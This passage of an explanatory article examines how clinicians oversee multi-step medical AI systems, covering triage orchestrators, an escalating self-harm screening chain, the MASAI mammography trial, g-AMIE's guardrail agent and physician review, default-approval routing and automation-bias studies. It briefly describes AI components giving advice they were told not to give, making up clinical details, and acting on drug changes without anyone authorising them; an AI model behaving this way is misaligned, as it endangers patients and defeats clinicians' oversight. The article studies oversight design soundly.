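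The way GPT-4o was selected may have contributed. Its score was the share of recommended kinds of test that it covered, divided by the number of tests it requested, so a component could improve its score by requesting fewer tests. Across all the systems, this score had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis. Bedi and colleagues also suggest that models from different companies write and format information differently, so that some of it gets lost or misread when it passes between them.

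The ten-point gap somewhat overstates the winner's advantage, because the winner was the best of many pipelines on the same test cases. But the best-of-breed pipeline beat only two of the other 25, and the best single model reached 75.6% on its own. These models are old, and newer ones may produce fewer made-up results. A hospital that tested each component separately would still have bought one of the worst pipelines, and it could have discovered this only by testing the whole sequence.

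### Missed emergencies

In *TriAgent*, Ibrahim, AlSanousi and Serag (2026) tested an orchestrator on 1,000 past emergency visits. Triage nurses had graded 334 of these as critical. The patients and their vital signs were real, but the researchers converted the hospital notes into vague first-person accounts like those a patient might give. The orchestrator, which runs on GPT-5-nano, must assess urgency first. It can then send a critical case straight to emergency escalation, or call modules that look up similar cases, draft a treatment and check drugs and allergies.

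TriAgent recognised 85.0% of the critical cases, while a single call to the same language model recognised 14.7%. Most of this difference probably comes from a conventional classifier rather than from orchestration. The classifier, trained on 415,423 emergency visits, sets TriAgent's urgency grade, and the single model had no such classifier. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-nano with Claude Sonnet 4.6, overall accuracy and the share of critical cases recognised barely changed, which also suggests that the language model was not the main reason for TriAgent's results.

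TriAgent still missed about 50 of the 334 critical cases. It also did not escalate all the critical cases it identified, because the classifier only recommends escalation and the orchestrator controls whether it happens. Of the 1,000 cases, 216 took the emergency route. Even if all 216 were critical, they made up only 65% of the critical cases. At least 118 critical patients therefore went through the ordinary process, which took a median of 186 seconds instead of 64 and ended in a treatment recommendation instead of an emergency alert.

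TriAgent also cannot hold a case until more information arrives. In an earlier version, 11 of 20 sample cases ended with a decision to hold until someone clarified the facts, and the physician who reviewed them considered this too passive. The designers removed the option, and the software now rewrites any remaining hold as a conditional order, such as giving fluids if blood pressure falls below a set level. On re-evaluation, all 20 outputs were acceptable, though these were the same cases that had prompted the change. Acting on incomplete information is often right in an emergency, but a hold also gives a clinician a chance to step in, and none of the 1,000 cases ended in one. Ibrahim and colleagues see the system as a second reader that reports shortly after a human has done the triage.

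TriAgent missed 15% of critical cases, which is fairly good compared with some other tools. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of 10,030 cases, included 1,185 patients in the most urgent category. One tool rated 67.1% of these patients as less urgent than they were, nearly always by one level. Another underrated 85.1%, and placed 45.1% at least two levels too low. These tools were tested on different patients and given different information from TriAgent, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

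In the simulated conversations of *PatientAgentBench* (2026), even weak agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when the danger was hidden in an ordinary request, and handled triage acceptably in 32% to 88% of conversations. Some processed prescription refills without first asking about symptoms. If the 58-year-old man asked for more blood-pressure tablets and mentioned in passing that he was tired, such an agent might simply renew the tablets. General ability was a poor guide to triage performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks but only 36% of the triage checks, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% of the triage checks.

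### A chain that can decide or escalate

Designers can let each component refer uncertain cases to the next one. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) built a chain of three components called Worker, Risk and Legal. Worker labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". Either of the first two labels ends the process, while "escalate" sends the text to Risk, which has the same options and can send it on to Legal. A human sees the text only if all three components escalate it.

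Each component queries its language model many times with the same question. It rules out a label once another is clearly more frequent, and it escalates if it reaches its query limit before one label is clearly the most frequent. The chain therefore makes more queries for ambiguous texts.

Missed cases accumulate along a chain like this. Suppose that a text shows real danger, and that each component independently has a 10% chance of calling it safe and a 30% chance of escalating it. The chance that the chain wrongly clears it is

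0.10 + (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.30² × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

and the chance that it reaches a human is 0.30³, or about 3%. If Worker's escalations went straight to a human instead, the chain would wrongly clear only 10% of dangerous texts, but the human would have to read 30% of them. The two extra components save a lot of reading at the price of more missed cases. They also can't rescue a text that Worker has already called safe, because they never see it.

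Karnam and Joshi tested the chain retrospectively on 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm and on 250 Reddit posts. At their preferred limit of 100 questions per component, a human would have seen 3.7% of the responses and 0.8% of the posts. The chain wrongly flagged 9.5% of the safe chatbot responses, compared with 15.9% for a single model call, although the sample was too small to be confident of the difference. It missed 28% of the responses that annotators had labelled unsafe, about the same as the single call, and 10% of the posts from a Reddit forum for people thinking about suicide. Asking the model more times did not reduce the misses.

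Karnam and Joshi largely blame faulty labels, with some justification, since annotators had marked some appropriate chatbot refusals as unsafe. But a clinician might well have wanted to see four of the five missed Reddit posts. Two expressed serious distress while denying suicidal intent, and two expressed distress indirectly. The fifth came from a person trying to help someone else.

The chain has a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, a component either escalates or gives the label its model would give most often. That label can still be wrong, and querying the model again does not correct a mistake it makes consistently. The paper also shows that errors grow much more slowly than the number of patients, but it counts only departures from the model's usual label as errors. The number of dangerous messages that the model consistently mislabels would grow in proportion to the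 number of patients.

The limit on questions also determines how much work humans get. With a limit of 75 questions, the chain sent 4.4% of the chatbot responses to a human. With a limit of 50, it sent all of them because no component had enough answers to rule anything out. An engineer who lowered the limit to save money could overwhelm the clinic's staff.

### The MASAI trial

The main randomised evidence on automated routing comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which recruited women at four sites in Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara.

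In the study reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the Transpara software gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. Nobody approved these assignments case by case. The software failed to analyse a mammogram 342 times, and in those cases the woman got standard double reading.

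Transpara also helped radiologists read the mammograms by showing them the score and marking suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. Under the protocol, radiologists were to read each image before switching on the marks. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

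| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but this could be chance, because the plausible range was from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

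Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest-grade type. The results are therefore encouraging, though the trial did not measure deaths.

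The routing probably explains the reduced workload better than it explains the additional cancers detected. In the control group, every mammogram had two readers. The router's only effect was to remove the second reader from more than nine in ten mammograms, which could hardly increase detection by itself. The scores and marks shown to the radiologists are a more likely cause, but the trial did not test them separately from the routing.

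The radiologists also often overrode the software. Transpara flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and under the protocol radiologists were supposed to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have added roughly 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the radiologist's final say was important for keeping false positives low.

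Single reading is the weak point, because only one radiologist has the chance to catch a cancer that scores below 10. A retrospective Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, examined the version of Transpara that MASAI used. It gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, so MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of the cancers that had escaped screening to one radiologist. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share for interval cancers barely changed.

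The trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening images. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) that the results might not carry over to other settings.

### Why narrow routing is easier to trust

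MASAI's router sent each mammogram to either one radiologist or two. A wrong choice could deprive the woman of a second opinion, but the first radiologist still had the complete image. If a consultation assistant cuts a patient's history short, the clinician who checks its plan doesn't have the complete history.

The outcome in MASAI was also measurable. Tissue tests showed which recalled women had cancer, and the regional cancer registry helped to identify cases that screening had missed. No similar registry records when history-taking ended too soon. Even urgency is partly a matter of opinion, since nurses often disagree on the grades that TriAgent's evaluation treated as correct. Researchers can still measure whether an orchestrator's patients do better overall, but if they do worse, it may be hard to tell which transition caused it.

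Testing a whole orchestrator as thoroughly as MASAI tested one routing rule would also be slow. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to compare that rule with standard practice, because interval cancers are rare, and its main result came out almost five years after recruitment began. Some of an orchestrator's decisions matter only in rare emergencies, and its developers would probably replace the underlying model several times before such a trial ended.

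Even a narrow router needs monitoring after it has passed its tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers prospectively ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it influence anyone's care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed resetting. Engineers can find such a shift in a mammography AI by comparing the distribution of scores before and after, and correct it by changing one number, the threshold. An orchestrator that reads patients' own words has many more places where a similar shift could occur, including the wording of its prompts.

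## How can a clinician control the transitions without watching every step?

A clinician can let the software run most of a consultation but keep control of the transition at which its conclusions reach the patient. The software can ask another question or finish taking the history without permission, but it can't tell the patient what is wrong until a physician agrees. How well this works depends largely on how much the physician can still review and correct at that point.

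Having a physician watch every step is safer, but it takes almost as much of the physician's time as holding the conversation personally. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a Boston clinic. AMIE questioned 100 patients before their urgent-care appointments while a physician watched each conversation live over a video call. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, and they added or corrected something in only three, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. These were fairly safe cases, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

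### One locked transition

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of AMIE designed for asynchronous oversight. It takes the patient's history without a live supervisor, and a physician reviews the case afterwards, before the patient hears a diagnosis.

g-AMIE makes two transitions by itself. It begins with an intake phase, asking about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history, and moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns. It then tests its hypotheses with questions that might separate one diagnosis from another, updating the list as it goes. When its confidence is high enough, or it reaches another limit, it closes the conversation. It reads a summary back to the patient, asks for corrections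 and questions, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

g-AMIE might identify anaemia or heart failure as a possible cause of the 58-year-old's breathlessness and ask whether his ankles swell, but it is not allowed to tell him about either possibility.

A separate component, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individualised medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for the patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, a test or a lifestyle change. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn so that the patient isn't kept waiting. The component that holds the conversation is already instructed not to give advice, but because its model is trained to be helpful, it may still answer a worried patient who asks whether they have cancer.

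The line between a question and advice is not always clear. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them. In one test consultation, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation.

After the conversation, another component writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what someone has measured or observed (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and what to do next (plan). It writes the parts in that order so that the diagnoses build on facts it has already recorded. It then drafts a message to the patient.

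The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

g-AMIE has two safeguards. A guardrail agent checks replies during the conversation, but it is a language model and can misjudge them. The second safeguard is much stronger because the final message can't go out until a physician releases it.

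Having the transcript on the screen matters because the note can be wrong. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found its reasoning sensible.

### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 scenarios played by trained actors. They ran each scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to take a history without giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

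| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intakes free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The guardrails worked well. Raters found possible advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 conversations and definite advice in none. But only one rater checked each conversation, which is a weakness because raters often disagree about what counts as advice.

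The history was good but incomplete. g-AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. A good clinician would not ask about all of them. Still, the software controlled when the questioning ended, and a physician who finds a gap later can only request another consultation. The raters judged that 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases contained too little information for a decision.

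Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. This figure is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study. The saving is smaller than one might expect, given that the AI held the entire conversation. g-AMIE's notes were long, and physicians said in interviews that editing them was mentally demanding.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the trial as a contest between AI and clinicians. The human groups had no training in this unfamiliar way of working, and physicians normally form and share a diagnosis as they talk. The patients were actors, everything happened in text, and the 60 scenarios don't represent the mix of cases in a real clinic. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also funded the study. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual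 care*, Google Research has since announced a larger study with the US provider Included Health.

### Edits that made the diagnosis worse

The last row of the table raises a problem for this design. The physicians' edits failed to improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%, which means they improved 4 cases, worsened 13 and left 43 about the same. On diagnosis alone, the patients would have done slightly better if the physicians had left g-AMIE's list unchanged.

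The results have some innocent explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so edits had more room to worsen them than to improve them, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may account for part of the pattern. Physicians also often edited for brevity, for example by deleting g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses. Some were thinking about billing or the next clinician to read the note, while the raters may have had other readers in mind.

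The edits also had benefits that the diagnostic score doesn't measure. They tended to improve the follow-up advice, and physicians were consistently able to correct details that g-AMIE had made up. But the raters thought physicians had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

A clinic can set different rules for approving a message and for rewriting it. The trial gives little support for letting a reviewer freely rewrite g-AMIE's diagnoses. It provides less evidence about the value of being able to hold a message back, because there were no real patients to harm. A clinic could let physicians hold any message without explanation but ask them for a short reason before they change a diagnosis. Nobody has tested that arrangement, but it would at least make the physician look at the evidence again.

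### A pathway fixed in advance

g-AMIE judges for itself when the history is complete. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* would take that judgement away from the model. An AI agent could propose a next step, but ordinary software would check whether the pathway permits it, what evidence it needs and whether a clinician has to act first. If the pathway doesn't include the proposed transition, everything stops.

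The checks cover both the order in which components run and the data that passes between them. Each result carries its units, source, confidence and validation status, and the designers set how long it stays valid. A component can't run on a CT scan made with settings outside the range on which it was tested. If two components disagree, the case goes to a reconciliation step or to a clinician, and the software may not silently average their answers. Designers can also block a treatment component from starting until someone has entered the patient's contraindications, the reasons a drug might be unsafe for that patient.

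Clinicians control the transitions mostly before any patient arrives, by deciding what the pathway allows. During the consultation they only have to handle the review points and the stops. Compulsory questions, such as one about new medicines, would prevent some of the gaps that a reviewer of g-AMIE can only discover afterwards.

The price is that strict checks sometimes stop cases that were fine. Suppose a pathway has six checks, each of which wrongly stops 3% of cases, and that these mistakes are independent. The share of cases with at least one needless stop is then

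1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

or about 33 in every 200 consultations. Each one gives a clinician something to sort out. The proposal itself warns that a technically correct safeguard can fail by creating too many alerts.

The clinical harness is still a design. Its osteoporosis example specifies nine components but does not present them all as existing, validated tools. The design sensibly includes running the system silently alongside normal care before anybody relies on it. This would show staff how many stops to expect, which cases the system would have stopped, and how often it would have disagreed with the clinicians.

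### Going ahead unless someone objects

A third design, from the company Altitude, comes from long-term care for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, where each patient needs many small decisions. In Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, the software sorts every proposed action in one of three ways:

- It acts alone on routine jobs, such as booking a visit or sending a refill reminder.
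- It proposes a standard increase in medication and goes ahead if the clinician doesn't reply within a set time.
- It waits for a clinician's decision on new drugs, unusual patients and anything that conflicts with the patient's stated wishes.

The sorting depends on the risk of the action, the software's confidence and how closely the patient resembles those in its training data. Only the last route is strictly a gate. The middle route allows an action to happen without anyone authorising it, so it belongs at A3 on Liu and Liu's gradient, even though it looks like human approval.

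One reason for the middle route is that waiting for approval can also do harm. Doctors often leave a treatment unchanged even when it isn't working, a habit known as therapeutic inertia. If a request for a higher dose sits in an inbox for a month, the patient's blood pressure stays high during that time.

The software can't distinguish a clinician who agrees from one who never saw the request. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, staff e-mailed AMIE's transcript to the patient's doctor before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they had no chance to read the transcript or its summary, partly because of delivery delays, even though they were about to see the patient. If the transcript had ended in a proposed prescription with a deadline, a system like this would have counted all 16 as consent.

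Suppose the 58-year-old's blood pressure is still high, and the software proposes a larger dose of his new tablets. His own doctor might suspect that the tablets are making him tired. But she is on leave, the deadline passes on Sunday night, and the dose goes up on Monday.

Whether the software should go ahead by default when a clinician hasn't read a proposal in time depends on how much harm a wrong change does compared with a delay. Suppose clinicians fail to read 200 proposals in time, and 5% of those are wrong. If the software goes ahead, 190 patients get the right change without delay and 10 get a wrong one. If it waits, the 190 are delayed and the 10 are protected. Going ahead is better only if a wrong change does less than 19 times as much harm as a delay. That is easily true of an appointment reminder, but much less clear for a drug that could make an older patient faint and break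 a hip.

Defaults could also distort what the clinic learns about the software. Singh and colleagues want to give the software more freedom as its track record grows, moving decisions from the waiting route to the default route and eventually to full autonomy. If a clinic counted unanswered proposals as successes, the software would gain freedom fastest where clinicians were too busy to read the proposals. The clinic should count only proposals that someone opened. How the routing would work in practice is unknown, because the paper's simulations tested how the software learns treatment decisions and did not include clinicians responding to requests.

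A safer default is to leave the patient with the more cautious option if the clinician doesn't reply. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe a coaching chatbot that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. A second language model checks each message for signs of danger while the first one writes the reply. If it finds a serious concern, such as active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. The conversation stays paused unless the therapist decides to restore access.

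This also has drawbacks. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted its thresholds.

g-AMIE would need something similar before it could safely take unscreened patients. Its reviewing physicians could only send a message or request a follow-up, and several wanted to be able to phone the patient or call an ambulance. If the man with the tight chest is having a heart attack, he can't wait for an asynchronous review, however careful it is.

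### Choosing which cases a human sees

When there are too many cases to review, there has to be some way to select which ones a human checks. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the model how sure it is and sending the doubtful cases to a human works rather poorly. The model gave 96% of its decisions a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, so its scores did little to separate the good decisions from the bad.

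The task was to sort the treatment histories of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model had to classify each change in a patient's drugs as a new line of therapy or a continuation of the old one. The answer can depend on why the doctor made the change, which the records often leave out.

Evidence-calibrated selection ignores the model's stated confidence. It groups similar treatment changes together and looks at how often clinicians have overturned the model's decisions on changes of that kind. The estimated chance that a new decision is wrong is

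(overturned + 4 × prior) / (reviewed + 4)

where "reviewed" is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, and "overturned" is how many they reversed. The prior is a starting guess, based on how clinicians usually classify that kind of change. It has the same weight as four reviewed decisions, so it matters a lot at first and fades as reviews accumulate.

Suppose a patient restarts the same drugs after a break, and the model calls it a new line. Clinicians have mostly called such restarts a continuation, so the prior chance that the model is wrong is 0.7. They have checked three earlier decisions like this one and overturned two. The estimated chance of error is (2 + 2.8) / 7, or about 69%. For a switch to a different class of drug, where clinicians have agreed with the model all 50 times, the estimate falls to about 0.1%.

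The system then multiplies the probabilities that each decision in a patient's history is right, and sends the histories with the lowest products to clinicians. The clinicians' answers update the counts before the next round. Rare kinds of change start with little evidence, so clinicians tend to see them early.

Oni and colleagues simulated this with 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already classified. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before only 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected mistake.

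| How the system chose patients | Share reviewed to reach 5% error |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which were wrong | 29.8% |
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% |
| The model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Random choice | 81.9% |

A real team would have to review more than 44.6% of patients, because it wouldn't know when the error had reached 5% and would have to rely on the method's estimate. That estimate typically fell to 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients. It was cautious, since the true error by then was about 2%. A team that relied on the model's stated confidence in the same way would have had to review 84%.

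This is a clear improvement, but the problem is easier than the one a live clinic faces. Researchers can review old records in any order, while a patient with chest pain can't wait for the next round of review. The method also counts every patient with a mistake equally, so a clinic would have to add its own weights for dangerous mistakes.

More seriously, the method treats every reversal by a clinician as proof that the model was wrong. This is reasonable when clinicians are applying a study's own definitions, but in g-AMIE's trial, physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse about three times as often as they improved it. A system that learned from such edits could become less confident in its best diagnoses and send more of them to physicians, whose edits could make them worse.

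Scult and colleagues choose cases with several simpler rules. Their system has handled more than 350,000 conversations, and a language model scores all of them. Clinicians look first at the safety events, and they review low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which is a particularly good idea because they would otherwise rarely see the cases that the automated checks had missed. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company, so outside confirmation would be welcome.

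Random sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a clinic reads 200 unflagged conversations and finds no missed emergencies, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, since a rate of 1.5% would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 unflagged conversations would include 150 missed emergencies. The clinic therefore also needs to test deliberately for known dangers, for example with simulated patients.

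### How much time the reviews take

Suppose a clinic handles 200 consultations a day, each with six transitions, and a clinician spends 20 seconds approving each transition. The total is

200 × 6 × 20 seconds ≈ 6.7 hours

If the clinic instead gates only the transition from plan to patient, and the clinician spends a full minute on it, the total is

200 × 60 seconds ≈ 3.3 hours

With a single approval gate, the clinician spends half as much time in total as she would approving each transition, and has three times as long for each decision. She can also see the whole case, whereas a clinician who approves the end of history-taking in 20 seconds barely has time to read the history.

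But the assumed one minute per review is probably optimistic. The single gate saves time only if each review takes less than two minutes, and g-AMIE's reviews took about 60% as long as a full text consultation. If a consultation takes ten minutes, a review takes six, and 200 reviews take 20 hours. That is much less than the 33 hours needed to do all the consultations by hand, but far more than one clinician can do in a day. A clinic that planned for one minute per review and needed six would soon have a queue, and its clinicians would be tempted to approve cases without reading them.

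Shorter notes and a screen that lists warning signs and missing answers first would save the clinician time. Beyond that, the main way to save time is to review fewer transitions.

### Where to put the gates

That time is best spent on transitions that could do serious harm and would be hard to reverse. The table applies this to the consultation assistant. The choices are illustrative, and a clinic would need to check them against its own patients.

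| Transition | If it goes wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One history question → the next | The patient loses a few seconds | Software acts alone |
| History → diagnosis | The diagnosis rests on missing facts, but someone can still ask | Software acts after fixed checks, and the reviewer sees the transcript |
| Plan → appointment booking | Someone cancels it | Software acts, and staff can undo it |
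| Any phase → emergency team | A false alarm wastes time, but a missed emergency can kill | Software acts at once, and a human takes over |
| Plan → diagnosis sent to the patient | He may act on it before anyone corrects it | Gate |
| Plan → new drug or higher dose | The drug may harm him before anyone notices | Gate, with no default approval |

An action's risk doesn't always match how easily it can be undone. Mistakenly telling a man that he may have cancer might cause no physical injury, but a later correction can't undo the week he spent frightened. The right control can also change during a case. Booking a routine appointment is easy to undo, unless the patient has just mentioned crushing chest pain and goes home to wait for the appointment instead of getting urgent care.

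A clinic can relax a gate when the evidence supports it. After several hundred reviewed cases without a serious correction, it might let the software send one narrow kind of message without review and keep checking a sample. If the developer then replaces the underlying model, the clinic should restore the gate until the new version has its own record.

This would cut the 20 hours to 7.4 if 60 of the 200 consultations ended in a drug, a diagnosis or something else that is hard to take back. Reviewing those 60 for six minutes each would take 6 hours, and checking a random tenth of the other 140 would add 1.4 hours. The remaining 126 patients would get messages that no clinician had read, so those messages could contain only things that are easy to correct, such as a booking or general information about blood tests.

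## Do clinicians notice when the system is wrong?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's mistakes, but they also accept some they would have avoided on their own. An approval gate protects the patient only if the person approving the plan can spot a bad one. The size of the problem is uncertain. In some experiments, clinicians got most cases wrong after bad advice, while a large trial in two working hospitals found no detectable change in what doctors wrote.

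### How much experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that the researchers had prepared but presented as the output of a new AI product. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, the standard scores for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

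Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten radiology residents early in their training with ten who had finished a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read written reports of 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT had drafted and two radiologists had checked. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a fitting estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one of the two, so about half of the estimates were misleading.

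| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Atman: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Atman: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The figures for Dratsch's radiologists are for the BI-RADS category, and those for Atman's residents are for the recommended next step, such as a biopsy.

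The early-stage residents did worst in cases of cancer, where errors matter most. They chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 with a fitting estimate, but only 12 times out of 25 with a misleading one. They had some doubts about the misleading estimates, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for the fitting ones, but these doubts often weren't strong enough to change their decision. The advanced residents' confidence dropped much more, from 5 for the fitting estimates to 1 for the misleading ones.

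Surprisingly, the trainees in Atman's study resisted bad advice, while the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's did not. The most likely explanation is that the errors in Atman's study were easier to see. The misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the appropriate ones, and the report beside them described the lesion in words. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge an image, and they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Experience may therefore protect clinicians better against glaring errors than against plausible ones. With only ten residents at each stage, Atman's study is too small to settle this.

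### Advice from language models

A language model presents its diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that such a diagnosis is hard to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. A radiologist, by contrast, can at least look at the part of the image that the software marked.

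*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

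Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

These averages probably understate how strongly a wrong answer swayed the doctors who read it. Only three of the six cases contained errors, and about 30% of the physicians did not consult the model. If the errors did harm only in the flawed cases, and only to the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, the loss in those cases was about

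14 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points

But wrong recommendations may not have caused all of this loss. The comparison group received good advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the benefit of right ones, and the trial had no group working without AI to separate the two. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that the course did not fully protect physicians from wrong recommendations, but can't show whether the course helped.

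Other experiments suggest that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of AI support for written cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased recommendations, which err in a consistent direction, reduced the clinicians' accuracy.

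A doctor who agrees with a system's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement is not always automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish automation bias from mistakes doctors would make anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and produced possible diagnoses each time, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations.

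When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers might have attributed the full 55.8% to the software instead of the 17-point difference. Even that difference could be due to chance, because the main suggestion was wrong in too few consultations. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately hard, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

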